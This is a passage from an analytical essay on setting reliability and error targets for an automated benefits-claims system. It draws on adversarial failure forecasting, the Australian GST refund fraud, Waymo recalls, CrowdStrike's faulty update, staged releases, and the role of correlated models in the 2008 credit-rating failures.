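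Their method looks at how this probability, r, grows among the worst inputs as the sample gets larger. It assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln r by the same factor, and estimates that factor from the ten worst inputs in the test. Suppose the office runs 1,000 test claims many times each. The worst 1% of claims fail at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst 0.1% fail at least 1% of the time. Then −ln r has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Repeating that factor gives the forecast:

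| Worst claim in | Chance that it fails each time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Only the first two rows come from the test, and the rest are forecasts. Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 inputs to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider set of tests, their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the inputs.

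A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for an office with a fixed limit, but an estimate that rough is still much better than assuming that a clean test means no risk. The method could still miss a fault with a specific trigger, such as a new payslip layout, if nothing in the sample resembles that trigger.

For deliberate misuse, the main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test inputs and the later inputs from the same source. They note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which they did not study. Their forecast for a million inputs therefore describes what someone would find in a million blind attempts. A searcher who learns from each attempt should do better, so the office can treat the forecast as a minimum.

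Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single input causes failures often. If an input causes a failure 1% of the time and the office lets someone resubmit it freely, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### A refund fraud that spread online

A fraud against Australia's refund system for goods and services tax (GST) shows how fast people can share and reuse a method. Businesses report this sales tax in regular statements and receive a refund if they paid more than they collected. The tax office handled 11.2 million statements in 2022–23, according to ANAO, the national audit office. The tax office uses risk models to score refunds and decide which to investigate.

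To commit the fraud, people invented a business, often in their own name, registered it and filed a false statement to claim a refund. By May 2022, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) was investigating about A$850 million in payments to around 40,000 people. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) later reported an estimate of A$2.0 billion and more than 57,000 participants from April 2022 to June 2023. If each participant had filed only one false statement, those would have made up about 0.4% of all statements filed in those 15 months.

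Social media spread the scheme to people who might otherwise have known nothing about the tax, The New Daily (2023) reports. Some may have thought they were applying for a loan or government support. The ATO's *Statement on ANAO GST performance audit* says the fraud "proliferated at an unprecedented rate" and calls the response swift and decisive.

The tax office's checks blocked A$2.7 billion in suspect refunds before payment, according to Accounting Times' *Audit office damns ATO safeguards in wake of $2bn GST fraud*. If that figure and the A$2.0 billion cover separate claims from the same scheme, about 43% of the money claimed was paid out. Individual false claims ranged from A$8,100 to A$32.3 million. The tax office also investigated 150 of its own staff for suspected involvement, so the risk included insiders.

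The tax office began its operation against the fraud in April 2022, months after warning signs appeared. Banks' reports of suspicious refunds rose between October 2021 and March 2022, and the office noticed a sharp increase in attempts from December 2021. Different parts of the office were watching different signals, and ANAO found no procedure for a large-scale fraud. The office had an incident procedure for new kinds of fraud by third parties, but did not use it because this fraud exploited a known risk. ANAO recommended that the office agree on triggers for escalation and decide clearly who can start a rapid response.

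The case is weak evidence about people searching for rare failures, because nobody needed to discover an obscure flaw. It is stronger evidence that a, the share of people exploiting a known failure, can rise from almost nothing within months. An office that estimated a from its past fraud records would have set its target far too loosely.

### When AI does the searching

Finding a subtle flaw has often required scarce experts, but that is changing quickly in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

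Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each company had discovered flaws in part of the encryption that internet security relies on, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and, according to the companies, "have always existed". The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

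The statement illustrates why a clean record is poor evidence that a system will withstand someone who searches for flaws. The flaws were there all the years these systems seemed sound, and only the cost of finding them changed. If better tools cut the cost of searching the claims system from $10 million to $100,000, about 110 successful uses would repay the search, instead of 11,000.

Easier search also helps defenders. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports on an August 2026 open letter that predicts more frequent and more complicated attacks, but also describes a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that have built up over years. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both had planned to move to newer cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first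 half of 2027.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on who searches first and how long repairs take. A defender can search before release, with full access to the system, and correct every copy at once. But an attacker needs only one failure that the defender missed, and the Go experiments suggest there may be many. Slow repairs make an early search more valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so an office shouldn't assume that only friendly searchers have the best tools.

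### Choices for the person setting the target

An office cannot measure a and s in advance, as it can p, but it can change the conditions that determine them.

Limits on attempts make the search harder. If the online eligibility checker allowed each verified person 20 trials a day, ten million attempts would take 500,000 person-days instead of 28 hours. The limit helps much less if attackers can practise elsewhere, for example by testing claims on a commercial model that the office also uses and submitting only the successful ones to the office. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it against a private one. Keeping the model secret therefore delays attackers but is not enough by itself to stop them.

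Delaying feedback slows a searcher who needs each result before choosing the next attempt. If results take ten working days, the searcher gets only 25 rounds a year, although each round can include many claims under different names. Honest claimants also have to wait, and they may need the money now. Delay therefore makes more sense for trial calculations and unusually large payments than for ordinary benefits. The office still has to explain its refusals so that people can appeal.

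Varied checks reduce s. If the office randomly assigned each claim to one of three different checks and the failure got past only one of them, s would fall from 90% to 30%, and most attempts would leave evidence of the trick. Random audits also help. If 10,000 claimants a year exploit the failure, it causes about 36 errors per working day. With 40 audits a day, it would take at least 14 days on average to raise an alarm, after about 500 errors. This assumes the auditors also check evidence from outside the file.

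Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while attackers are still trying to learn. An office could do this by looking for unusual features that many recent claims share and sending those claims to staff.

A cap on payments is probably the most dependable measure, because it works even if the office's estimates of a and s are badly wrong. Suppose the office limits automatic payments to new claimants to a total of $500,000 a week, and staff must approve anything above that. A two-week failure that only new claimants can exploit then costs at most $1 million. The cap needs to rise in a recession, or honest new claimants will wait longest when they most need help. A cap on the size of each payment reduces the gain per success, and would have stopped an A$32.3 million refund from going out unchecked.

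The office can also pay people to search before release. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, $30,000 pays for 30 million random attempts, which give a 95% chance of finding the one-in-ten-million failure. Skilled searchers should need fewer attempts.

Two teams searching separately would give a rough idea of how many failures remain unfound. If each finds 20 failures and ten are the same, the usual estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 failures in total, of which the teams have found 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The person setting the target could require the office to repeat this search after every major update, with a budget at least as large as the amount a fraudster could expect to recover. They could also require the office to delay release while the teams are still finding failures that would repay the cost of the search.

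## Giving credit for faults that can be repaired

Finding a failure helps only if the office can correct it. One correction to software can reach every copy, whereas retraining thousands of people is slow and changes only some of them. An office that uses software might therefore ask to be allowed a higher error rate at launch, arguing that it will repair faults as they appear. It deserves some credit for this, but how much depends heavily on how many of its errors it recognises and whether its corrections work.

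### Why software can be easier to correct than people

Suppose the manual is wrong, and all 100 clerks in the human office misapply a rule that applies to a tenth of claims, making 100,000 errors a year. After a training course, 70 clerks apply the rule correctly. The other 30 still make 30,000 errors a year, and the office has to find out who they are. A model that misapplied the same rule would also make 100,000 errors a year, but one successful correction would remove them all.

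The best-known version of this argument concerns discrimination. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In the first, researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. The study took months, and its result was hard to act on. An average across employers did not show which of them discriminated, and training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

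The second study, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software used each patient's predicted health-care costs as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a test with the manufacturer, the researchers changed the software to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

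Mullainathan says researchers could test the health software's decisions about patients hundreds of thousands of times, which nobody can do with a hiring manager's decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms make discrimination far easier to detect, given the right safeguards. The health software's bias was easy to measure once researchers had the data, but by then the software had spread across the country and, Mullainathan estimates, affected roughly 100 million people. Mullainathan therefore makes the argument conditional on regulation that did not exist in 2019, including stored records of the data behind each algorithm and a well-funded agency to audit them.

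Some critics reject the whole approach. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes resistance to Mullainathan's article and a camp that wants AI kept out of some high-stakes decisions. Robodebt supports the narrower objection that an easily repaired fault can last for years because the people in charge do not want to repair it. Repairing a fault also does not compensate anyone for past errors.

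### A robotaxi fault and its repair

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update their software remotely, so it should be close to the ideal case for quick repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault in 3,067 vehicles. Some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off because the software had classified the car as blocking the bus.

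Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September 2025 and decided on 30 October to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. The rollout to all the vehicles ran from 5 to 17 November and ended eight weeks after the first case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, the last on 14 November, and there were no collisions.

The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether it had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March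 2026, so later changes may have helped.

A second problem has more clearly recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026, five of them on one day, when Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

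Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

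The June update may have made such errors rarer, but we can't tell from the number of incidents without knowing the number of freeway miles. Still, repairing a reported case is easier than repairing every case like it. A month after Waymo corrected cars that had missed signs in Phoenix, other cars drove between cones in California.

### A limit on the errors that remain

If repairs work, we can calculate how much they help without knowing which faults the system contains. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper limit on a program's average failure rate that depends only on how many faults the program had at the start and how long it has been in use. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out the derivation.

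Suppose a fault makes each decision wrong with probability λ, and the office removes the fault the first time this happens. The chance that the fault is still there after t decisions is (1 − λ)ᵗ, which is close to e^(−λt) when λ is small. The error rate to expect from this fault at that point is therefore

λe^(−λt).

This is small if λ is large, because the office has almost certainly removed the fault. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes an error. To find the worst value in between, differentiate with respect to λ. The result, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), is zero when λ = 1/t. Putting that back into the formula gives a maximum of 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the error rate is at most

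N/(e·t).

The table shows how this works for single faults after the office has decided 1,000,000 claims.

| The fault makes one decision wrong in | Chance that it is still there | Expected errors per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Each fault can contribute at most 0.37 errors per million. An office that notices and corrects every error could therefore start with 20 unknown faults and, after a year, expect at most about 7 errors per million from them.

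The formula also shows how much software gains from pooling its errors. Each of the 100 clerks decides only 10,000 claims a year. If every clerk started with 20 faults and learned only from their own mistakes, the limit after a year would be 20/(e × 10,000), or about 740 errors per million. The single model's limit is 100 times lower because an error on any claim leads to a correction that applies to all claims. Real clerks also learn from each other, so the true advantage is smaller.

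### When the office recognises only some errors

Most errors do not lead to a correction straight away, because nobody recognises them. If the detection probability is c, a fault survives t decisions with probability e^(−λct). It contributes most when λ = 1/(ct), and the limit becomes

N/(e·c·t).

Bishop and Bloomfield get the same result in a different form. They assume a fault causes d failures on average before someone corrects it, which gives a limit of Nd/(e·t). Here, d is 1/c.

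The next table applies this to 20 faults. Its last column shows how long the office would need to lower the limit to 105 errors per million, the average rate it is allowed if its errors follow the one-factor model with ρ = 0.1.

| Detection probability (c) | Limit after one year, per million | Time to reach 105 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | about 18 working days |
| 10% | 74 | about 8 months |
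| 1% | 740 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 7,400 | 70 years |

At c = 1%, the limit is only a quarter below the office's present average of 1,000 errors per million. The model also no longer has any advantage over clerks who notice all their own mistakes, though few clerks do. Credit for repair should therefore depend on a measured value of c. An office that does not know how many errors it misses has not shown that it will make the right updates, even if its software is easy to update.

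These figures assume that the office acts on the first error it recognises. If it waited for 50 reports of the same fault before investigating, the limit would be about 100 times higher (about 7,400 errors per million instead of 74 when c = 10%). Auditors should therefore look for the cause of every error they confirm, even when there are too few complaints to set off an alarm.

The office also has to estimate N. The earlier example of two search teams suggested about 40 failures in total, which would double the limits above. But these limits are worst cases, and the real error rate could be much lower. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested.

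Repair deserves much less credit against bad years. Suppose the system contains one fault that has no effect until a particular change in the law, and then makes 10% of decisions wrong. The fault causes no small early errors for the office to learn from. If the office counts the start of the bad year as the failure, the upper limit on the yearly chance of failure after T years is 1/(e·T). This limit falls to one in 1,000 only after 368 years.

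Bishop and Bloomfield allow N to be less than one, which helps if the office has good reason to think that no such fault exists. If the chance that the fault exists is 10%, the wait falls to 37 years, and if it is 0.1%, the system meets the requirement from the start. For large, dormant faults, evidence before launch that they are absent therefore helps far more than a promise to repair them.

### When repairs fail or conditions change

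Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the office corrects each fault completely, that removing one fault does not affect the others, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Real systems break all of these assumptions to some extent.

Partial repair is the easiest to allow for. If half of all corrections fail and leave the fault unchanged, each fault causes twice as many failures on average before it disappears, so the limit doubles. In the health-care example, 16% of the bias remained even though researchers knew the cause and worked with the manufacturer.

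A repair can also add a fault. If one repair in five does so, an office that starts with 20 faults will eventually have to remove 25. The extra five matter disproportionately because nobody has yet had a chance to notice them. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes the resulting "saw-tooth" pattern, in which the failure rate falls as people remove faults and jumps when a repair adds one.

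Changes in the inputs can do more damage. Bishop gives the example of a small program with three sections of ten lines each. Every run uses the first section and then either the second or the third. Testers send 99% of runs through the second section and 1% through the third, but in real use the runs divide evenly. The limit on the failure rate is then 17 times higher, almost entirely because of the rarely tested third section. For the claims office, a similar change would raise the limit from 7 errors per million to about 126. A recession could cause such a change if it brought in many claims of a type that used to be rare.

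If the testers had divided their runs evenly, no later change in the mix would have raised the limit. Bishop shows that a whole program can rarely be tested this evenly, but that extra tests of rarely used parts always lower the limit. The office can therefore test rare types of claim much more often than they occur.

### How updates break things that worked

Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses, but according to NHTSA, the school-bus fault appeared only with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions caused the old feature to produce the wrong result. A fault like this is hard to find by checking only the changed part.

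Machine-learning researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A new version can make fewer errors overall and still have many negative flips. Suppose the old version makes 1,000 errors a year and the new one makes 500. The new version might have corrected 500 errors and introduced none, or corrected 700 and introduced 200. The second outcome is more likely after retraining a model than after editing a single rule, because retraining can change the model's answer to any claim.

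The office can look for negative flips by running both versions on the same past claims and reviewing every claim where the answers differ. With yes-or-no decisions, the second update changes 900 answers in a year's claims, few enough for staff to read. The past claims have to include the kind of case that the update breaks. Anthropic, for example, needed a broader set of tests to discover the harm from its instruction to keep answers short.

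### How the repair channel can spread a fault

Sending an update to every copy of a system at once can spread a fault as well as a repair. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its protection software. The software expected 20 values, but the file led it to look for a 21st, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

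Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, which took days in some organisations. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent data files like this one to everyone at once. It has since begun to release them in stages.

A similar problem contributed to a series of outages in November 2026. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that faulty patches had caused outages at the National Security Agency and several banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch its systems. One security specialist told Forlini that there was not always time to test every update fully, because attackers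 could exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

In *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, Mathis (2026) quotes a description of the cluster of outages as probably a "lumpy coincidence", alongside reports that patching caused most of the failures. Both could be true, because many organisations were hurrying for the same reason, which would make failures more common in the same weeks even if each organisation broke something different. The evidence does not point to a single bad update that failed everywhere, as CrowdStrike's did.

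For the claims office, every repair is also an update that could introduce a large fault, so frequent repairs use up its allowance for bad years. With 20 repairs a year, the chance of each one introducing a 10% fault would have to be below 1 in 20,000, unless the office can stop the fault before it causes 2,000 errors.

### Releasing an update in stages

Releasing the update to a few claims first, as in the earlier trial on 5% of claims, gives the office time to do this. Suppose it uses the new version for 1% of claims for five working days, then 10% for another five, and then all claims. The new version decides 200 claims in the first stage and 2,000 in the second. At 40 audits a day, auditors can check all 200 claims in the first stage and a random 200 in the second. The office cancels the release if they find two or more errors in either stage.

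| Fault share of the new fault | Errors in the 1% stage | Errors in the 10% stage | Chance that the fault reaches all claims | Errors per day if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 200, but almost never reached | almost zero | 400 |
| 1% | 2 | 20, reached 35% of the time | 13% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 2, reached 94% of the time | 88% | 4 |

Without stages, the 10% fault would cause 2,000 errors in a week instead of 20, for the same amount of auditing. The rule would also cancel about 3.5% of good releases by chance, or one every two or three years with monthly releases.

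Staging misses most weak faults, so the office still needs its ordinary audits after a full release. Staging also does little against faults that depend on something rare. A type of claim that makes up one in 1,000 claims has only an 18% chance of appearing among the first 200. The office can raise that chance by choosing some of the first-stage claims by type instead of at random, as Bishop's example suggests, but no choice of claims will reveal a fault that begins on the first day of the next tax year.

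### When the repair is urgent

Releasing an update in stages has a drawback if the update repairs a serious fault, because the old version keeps deciding most claims in the meantime. It decides 99% of claims for five days and 90% for another five, which is equivalent to deciding every claim for 9.45 days. A 10% fault would cause about 3,780 more wrong decisions in that time, nearly twice the yearly limit, while a 0.1% fault would cause about 38.

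The office can compare the errors caused by waiting with the risk of a bad update. Suppose an update released to everyone would cause 2,000 errors if it contained a new 10% fault. For the existing 0.1% fault, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a bad update is above about 1.9%. For the existing 10% fault, waiting two weeks is never worthwhile, because it would cause more errors than the bad update.

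Shorter stages are often a good compromise. With one day at 1% and one day at 10%, the old 10% fault causes about 760 errors instead of 3,780, and the first day alone still has a 92% chance of exposing a new 10% fault. Even an urgent repair should go through a short first stage if a bad update could prevent the office from sending another one, as CrowdStrike's update did.

The office may also be able to stop the harm before the repair is ready. If the fault arrived with a recent update, the office can restore the previous version. If staff can tell which claims the fault affects, they can hold those claims or decide them by hand, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways while working on a remedy. Holding 400 claims a day for ten days would leave up to 4,000 people waiting, which is a serious hardship if they have no other income, but most of them would otherwise have received a wrong decision.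 The controls for stopping the system and restoring an earlier version should work even when the update channel does not.

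## What banking and insurance learned about shared model errors

Unlike an office that can restore last month's software, a bank cannot undo its loans when a recession begins, so it has to prepare in advance. Banking regulators therefore account for correlation between loan losses when they set the amount of capital each bank must hold. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 showed the danger of many firms relying on similar models of correlation.

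### Money for the worst year in 1,000

Banks expect some borrowers to default, or fail to repay. They cover the average loss with the interest they charge and money they set aside each year. Capital, which comes mainly from a bank's owners, absorbs losses above the average.

The international rules called Basel II calculate the minimum capital from Vasicek's one-factor model, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out. They use the 99.9% point, so losses should exceed a bank's capital about once in 1,000 years. If p is now a loan's average default rate and L is the share of the loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults in a downturn, the capital for each dollar lent is

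L × (N[(N⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)] − p).

The first term inside the outer brackets is the default rate in the worst year in 1,000. The formula subtracts p because the bank already covers average losses. The formula also includes an adjustment for company loans longer than a year.

Banks estimate p themselves, but regulators prescribe the factor correlation, ρ. The table shows how much ρ matters for loans with p = 1% and L = 40%.

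| Type of loan | ρ | Defaults in the worst year in 1,000 | Capital per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent borrowers | 0 | 1% | $0 |
| Credit cards and similar | 0.04 | 4.1% | $1.22 |
| Home mortgages | 0.15 | 11.0% | $4.01 |
| One-year loans to large companies | 0.19 | 14.0% | $5.21 |

All four types have the same average loss of 40 cents. The formula requires no capital if borrowers are independent, as Cao (2012) points out in *Regulatory Capital Determination and Its Implications for Internal Ratings-Based Credit Risk Model*, so the whole requirement comes from correlation between borrowers.

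The prescribed correlations are rough. For companies, regulators studied default records from the G10 group of large economies and chose values between 0.12 and 0.24, with a reduction for smaller firms. For consumer loans, they inferred the values from historical losses and large banks' own capital calculations. Cao describes the formula as a negotiated settlement between regulators and the industry. The credit-card value of ρ would allow the claims office an average error rate of 0.029%, while the mortgage value would allow only 0.0059%.

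Holding capital serves the same purpose as setting a stricter error limit. A regulator accepts a bank's average default rate and requires the bank to hold enough capital for a bad year. The claims office can correct only 2,000 errors a year, so it has to lower its average error rate until it can correct all the errors in a bad year. With an average of 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, its 99.9% point is 12,960 errors. It could cut the average to 0.0105%, or keep the average and arrange to correct 12,960 errors in a year. If each correction cost $1,000, the second option would require a reserve of about $12 million on top of the $1 million the office spends in an average year. Money works better for banks, though, because it repays a lender's loss but doesn't make up for a home that a claimant lost while waiting.

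The Basel Committee chose such a high percentage partly to allow for mistakes in banks' estimates and in the model itself. The office's limit of one year in 1,000 has no such margin, so if the office underestimates ρ, bad years will be more frequent than the limit allows. The formula also assumes that a bank spreads its lending widely, so supervisors have to deal with concentrated lending separately. Banks must also test how they would cope with particular bad events.

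### Making safe bonds out of risky ones

Rating agencies used closely related models for structured credit, which turns a pool of loans or bonds into new securities with different levels of risk. The agencies grade each security from AAA, the safest, down to C or D. Grades from AAA to BBB− count as "investment grade", and many pension funds and other investors are allowed to buy little else.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds. Each bond pays $1 unless it defaults, which has a probability of 10%, and then it pays nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two slices, called tranches, that each promise $1. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both bonds default.

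If the bonds are independent, the senior slice has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of failing. If they are perfectly correlated, they default together or not at all, so the senior slice has the same 10% risk as a single bond. In between, its risk is p² + φp(1 − p), the same formula as for two systems being wrong on the same claim. A correlation of φ = 0.2 between the defaults gives 2.8%, nearly three times the risk for independent bonds.

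Correlation moves risk from the junior slice to the senior one without changing the average loss on the whole pool. The junior slice fails 19% of the time if the bonds are independent, but only 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Somebody who bought only the senior slice because it looked safe could have ten times the expected loss they would have if the bonds were independent.

Larger pools produce more apparently safe securities. With three independent bonds and three slices, the safest slice fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in securities safer than the original bonds. Banks could also repeat the process by combining the junior slices from two separate pools and dividing them again. If each pool holds two bonds, the new senior slice fails only when both junior slices do, which is 3.6% of the time under independence. A security backed by such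 a pool is usually called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and a CDO made from slices of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. In each pool, the junior slice took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle slice took the next 6%, and the senior slice took the rest. The senior slice was therefore safe until more than 24 of the 100 bonds defaulted. It made up 88% of the pool and earned a AAA rating, although the bonds themselves were just below investment grade.

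The middle slices earned BBB−. When the researchers pooled all 40 and divided the pool the same way, the new middle slice earned AAA.

The researchers give the correlation within each pool as 20%, but their results fit a one-factor model with ρ = 0.04, in which the common factor has a weight of √0.04 = 0.2. That model gives about a 2% chance that losses reach the middle slice, in line with their 2.07%, whereas ρ = 0.2 would give about 9%. Their 40% and 60% would likewise correspond to ρ = 0.16 and ρ = 0.36. The table shows what happened to the ratings when one assumption was wrong.

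| Security | As assumed | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | ρ = 0.16 | ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior slice of one pool | AAA | AAA | A+ | A+ | BBB− |
| Middle slice of one pool | BBB− | B+ | CCC | BB− | B+ |
| Middle slice of the CDO-squared | AAA | BBB− | below the scale | B+ | C |

When the default rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, the original bonds fell two grades, from BB+ to BB−, and the middle slice of the CDO-squared fell from AAA to the lowest investment grade. At a default rate of 10%, that slice lost half of its expected payment.

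The ordinary senior slice was much sturdier. Doubling the default rate reduced its expected payment by only 0.01%. Its rating still fell to A+, because grades near the top differ very little in default rate. The rating agency Fitch puts all ten investment grades between 0.02% and 0.75% a year. Coval and colleagues conclude that large losses on such a slice were implausible without an economic catastrophe, but that even slight errors could badly damage a CDO-squared.

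Repeated layers of checks can have the same weakness. Suppose the claims office assumes that each extra check misses 4% of the faults that reach it, but each actually misses 10%. One check then lets through 2.5 times as many faults as expected, and two let through 6.25 times as many. The office should be most suspicious of a reliability figure calculated by multiplying several small numbers it has not measured.

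### The downgrades

In 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, including 14% of those initially rated AAA. Of 30 such AAA slices that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell below investment grade.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) counts downgrades across all the structured securities that Moody's rated. Moody's downgraded 885 slices of these securities in 2006, 6,801 in 2007 and 29,545 in the first nine months of 2008. The 885 slices downgraded in 2006 were only 1.2% of those outstanding at the start of the year, a smaller share than in any year from 2001 to 2004. Recent records gave investors little warning, as system B's record would in most years.

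Mortgages and home-equity loans backed 64% of the downgraded securities. By early 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written off about $520 billion in crisis-related losses. CDOs backed by other securities, mostly linked to housing, accounted for 42% of that.

### Correlated defaults, wrong estimates and shared models

It is easy to blame all of this on "correlation", but three different things went wrong.

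The defaults themselves were correlated because falling house prices left many borrowers owing more than their homes were worth at the same time. The CDOs that failed had little protection against this. In those Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70% of the underlying securities came directly from home loans and another 19% were slices of CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters contained mortgages from just two years, 2005 and 2006. A perfect model would not have prevented these defaults, but it would have shown investors how much they could lose.

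Even an accurate rating would not have shown when the losses would come. One company's bond may fail because of that company's bad luck, but in a large pool such bad luck averages out, leaving mostly the effect of the economy. Senior slices of the pool therefore tend to fail in deep recessions, when investors can least afford the losses. A claims office faces the same problem if a recession both changes the mix of claims and leaves claimants with no savings.

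The agencies also estimated the risk badly. Large-scale lending to subprime borrowers, those with poor credit records, was recent, so the agencies had little history from which to estimate default rates or correlation. In 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% or 2% for a long time. Fitch replied that the model "would break down completely" and that the damage could reach AAA securities. Coval and colleagues recommend treating default rates and correlations as uncertain instead of relying on one estimate, even though far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA. If the claims office estimated ρ at 0.04 when it was really 0.16, it would plan for 5,800 errors in its worst year in 1,000 and get 21,500.

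Finally, many firms used similar models, which spread each mistake across the market. The standard rating tools from Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's used versions of the model that Vasicek described. The banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they could structure each CDO to pass the agencies' tests. Benmelech and Dlugosz argue that any mistake in a rating model was compounded over the many similar CDOs that banks built with it. Moody's also acknowledged in May 2008 that a software bug in one of its models had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

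More than 80% of the slices had ratings from two or three agencies, which may have reduced "ratings shopping", in which a seller looks for the most generous agency. But a second rating could offer little protection against a wrong assumption about house prices if both agencies made it.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. If defaults are correlated, lenders can spread their loans across regions and years, and if an estimate is uncertain, they can hold more capital. But if everyone uses the same model, you can't tell how much of the market could be wrong at once from the model's average accuracy or the number of firms using it. In hiring, a shared algorithm can waste information even when it works well, but here investors had relied on the shared model's answer for their own safety.

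### What the rating agencies did with their models

Some of the evidence points to incentives rather than mathematics. Sellers paid the agencies for ratings, and in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured securities. US regulators later found messages in which one analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared what one major agency's model recommended for 916 CDOs with the ratings the agency gave. The model was fairly standard, and a simple simulation by the researchers gave similar results. But in 84% of cases the agency made the AAA slice larger than its model recommended, and the average increase was 12.1% of the whole CDO. The increase was largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices according to the model, where the agency raised the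 AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

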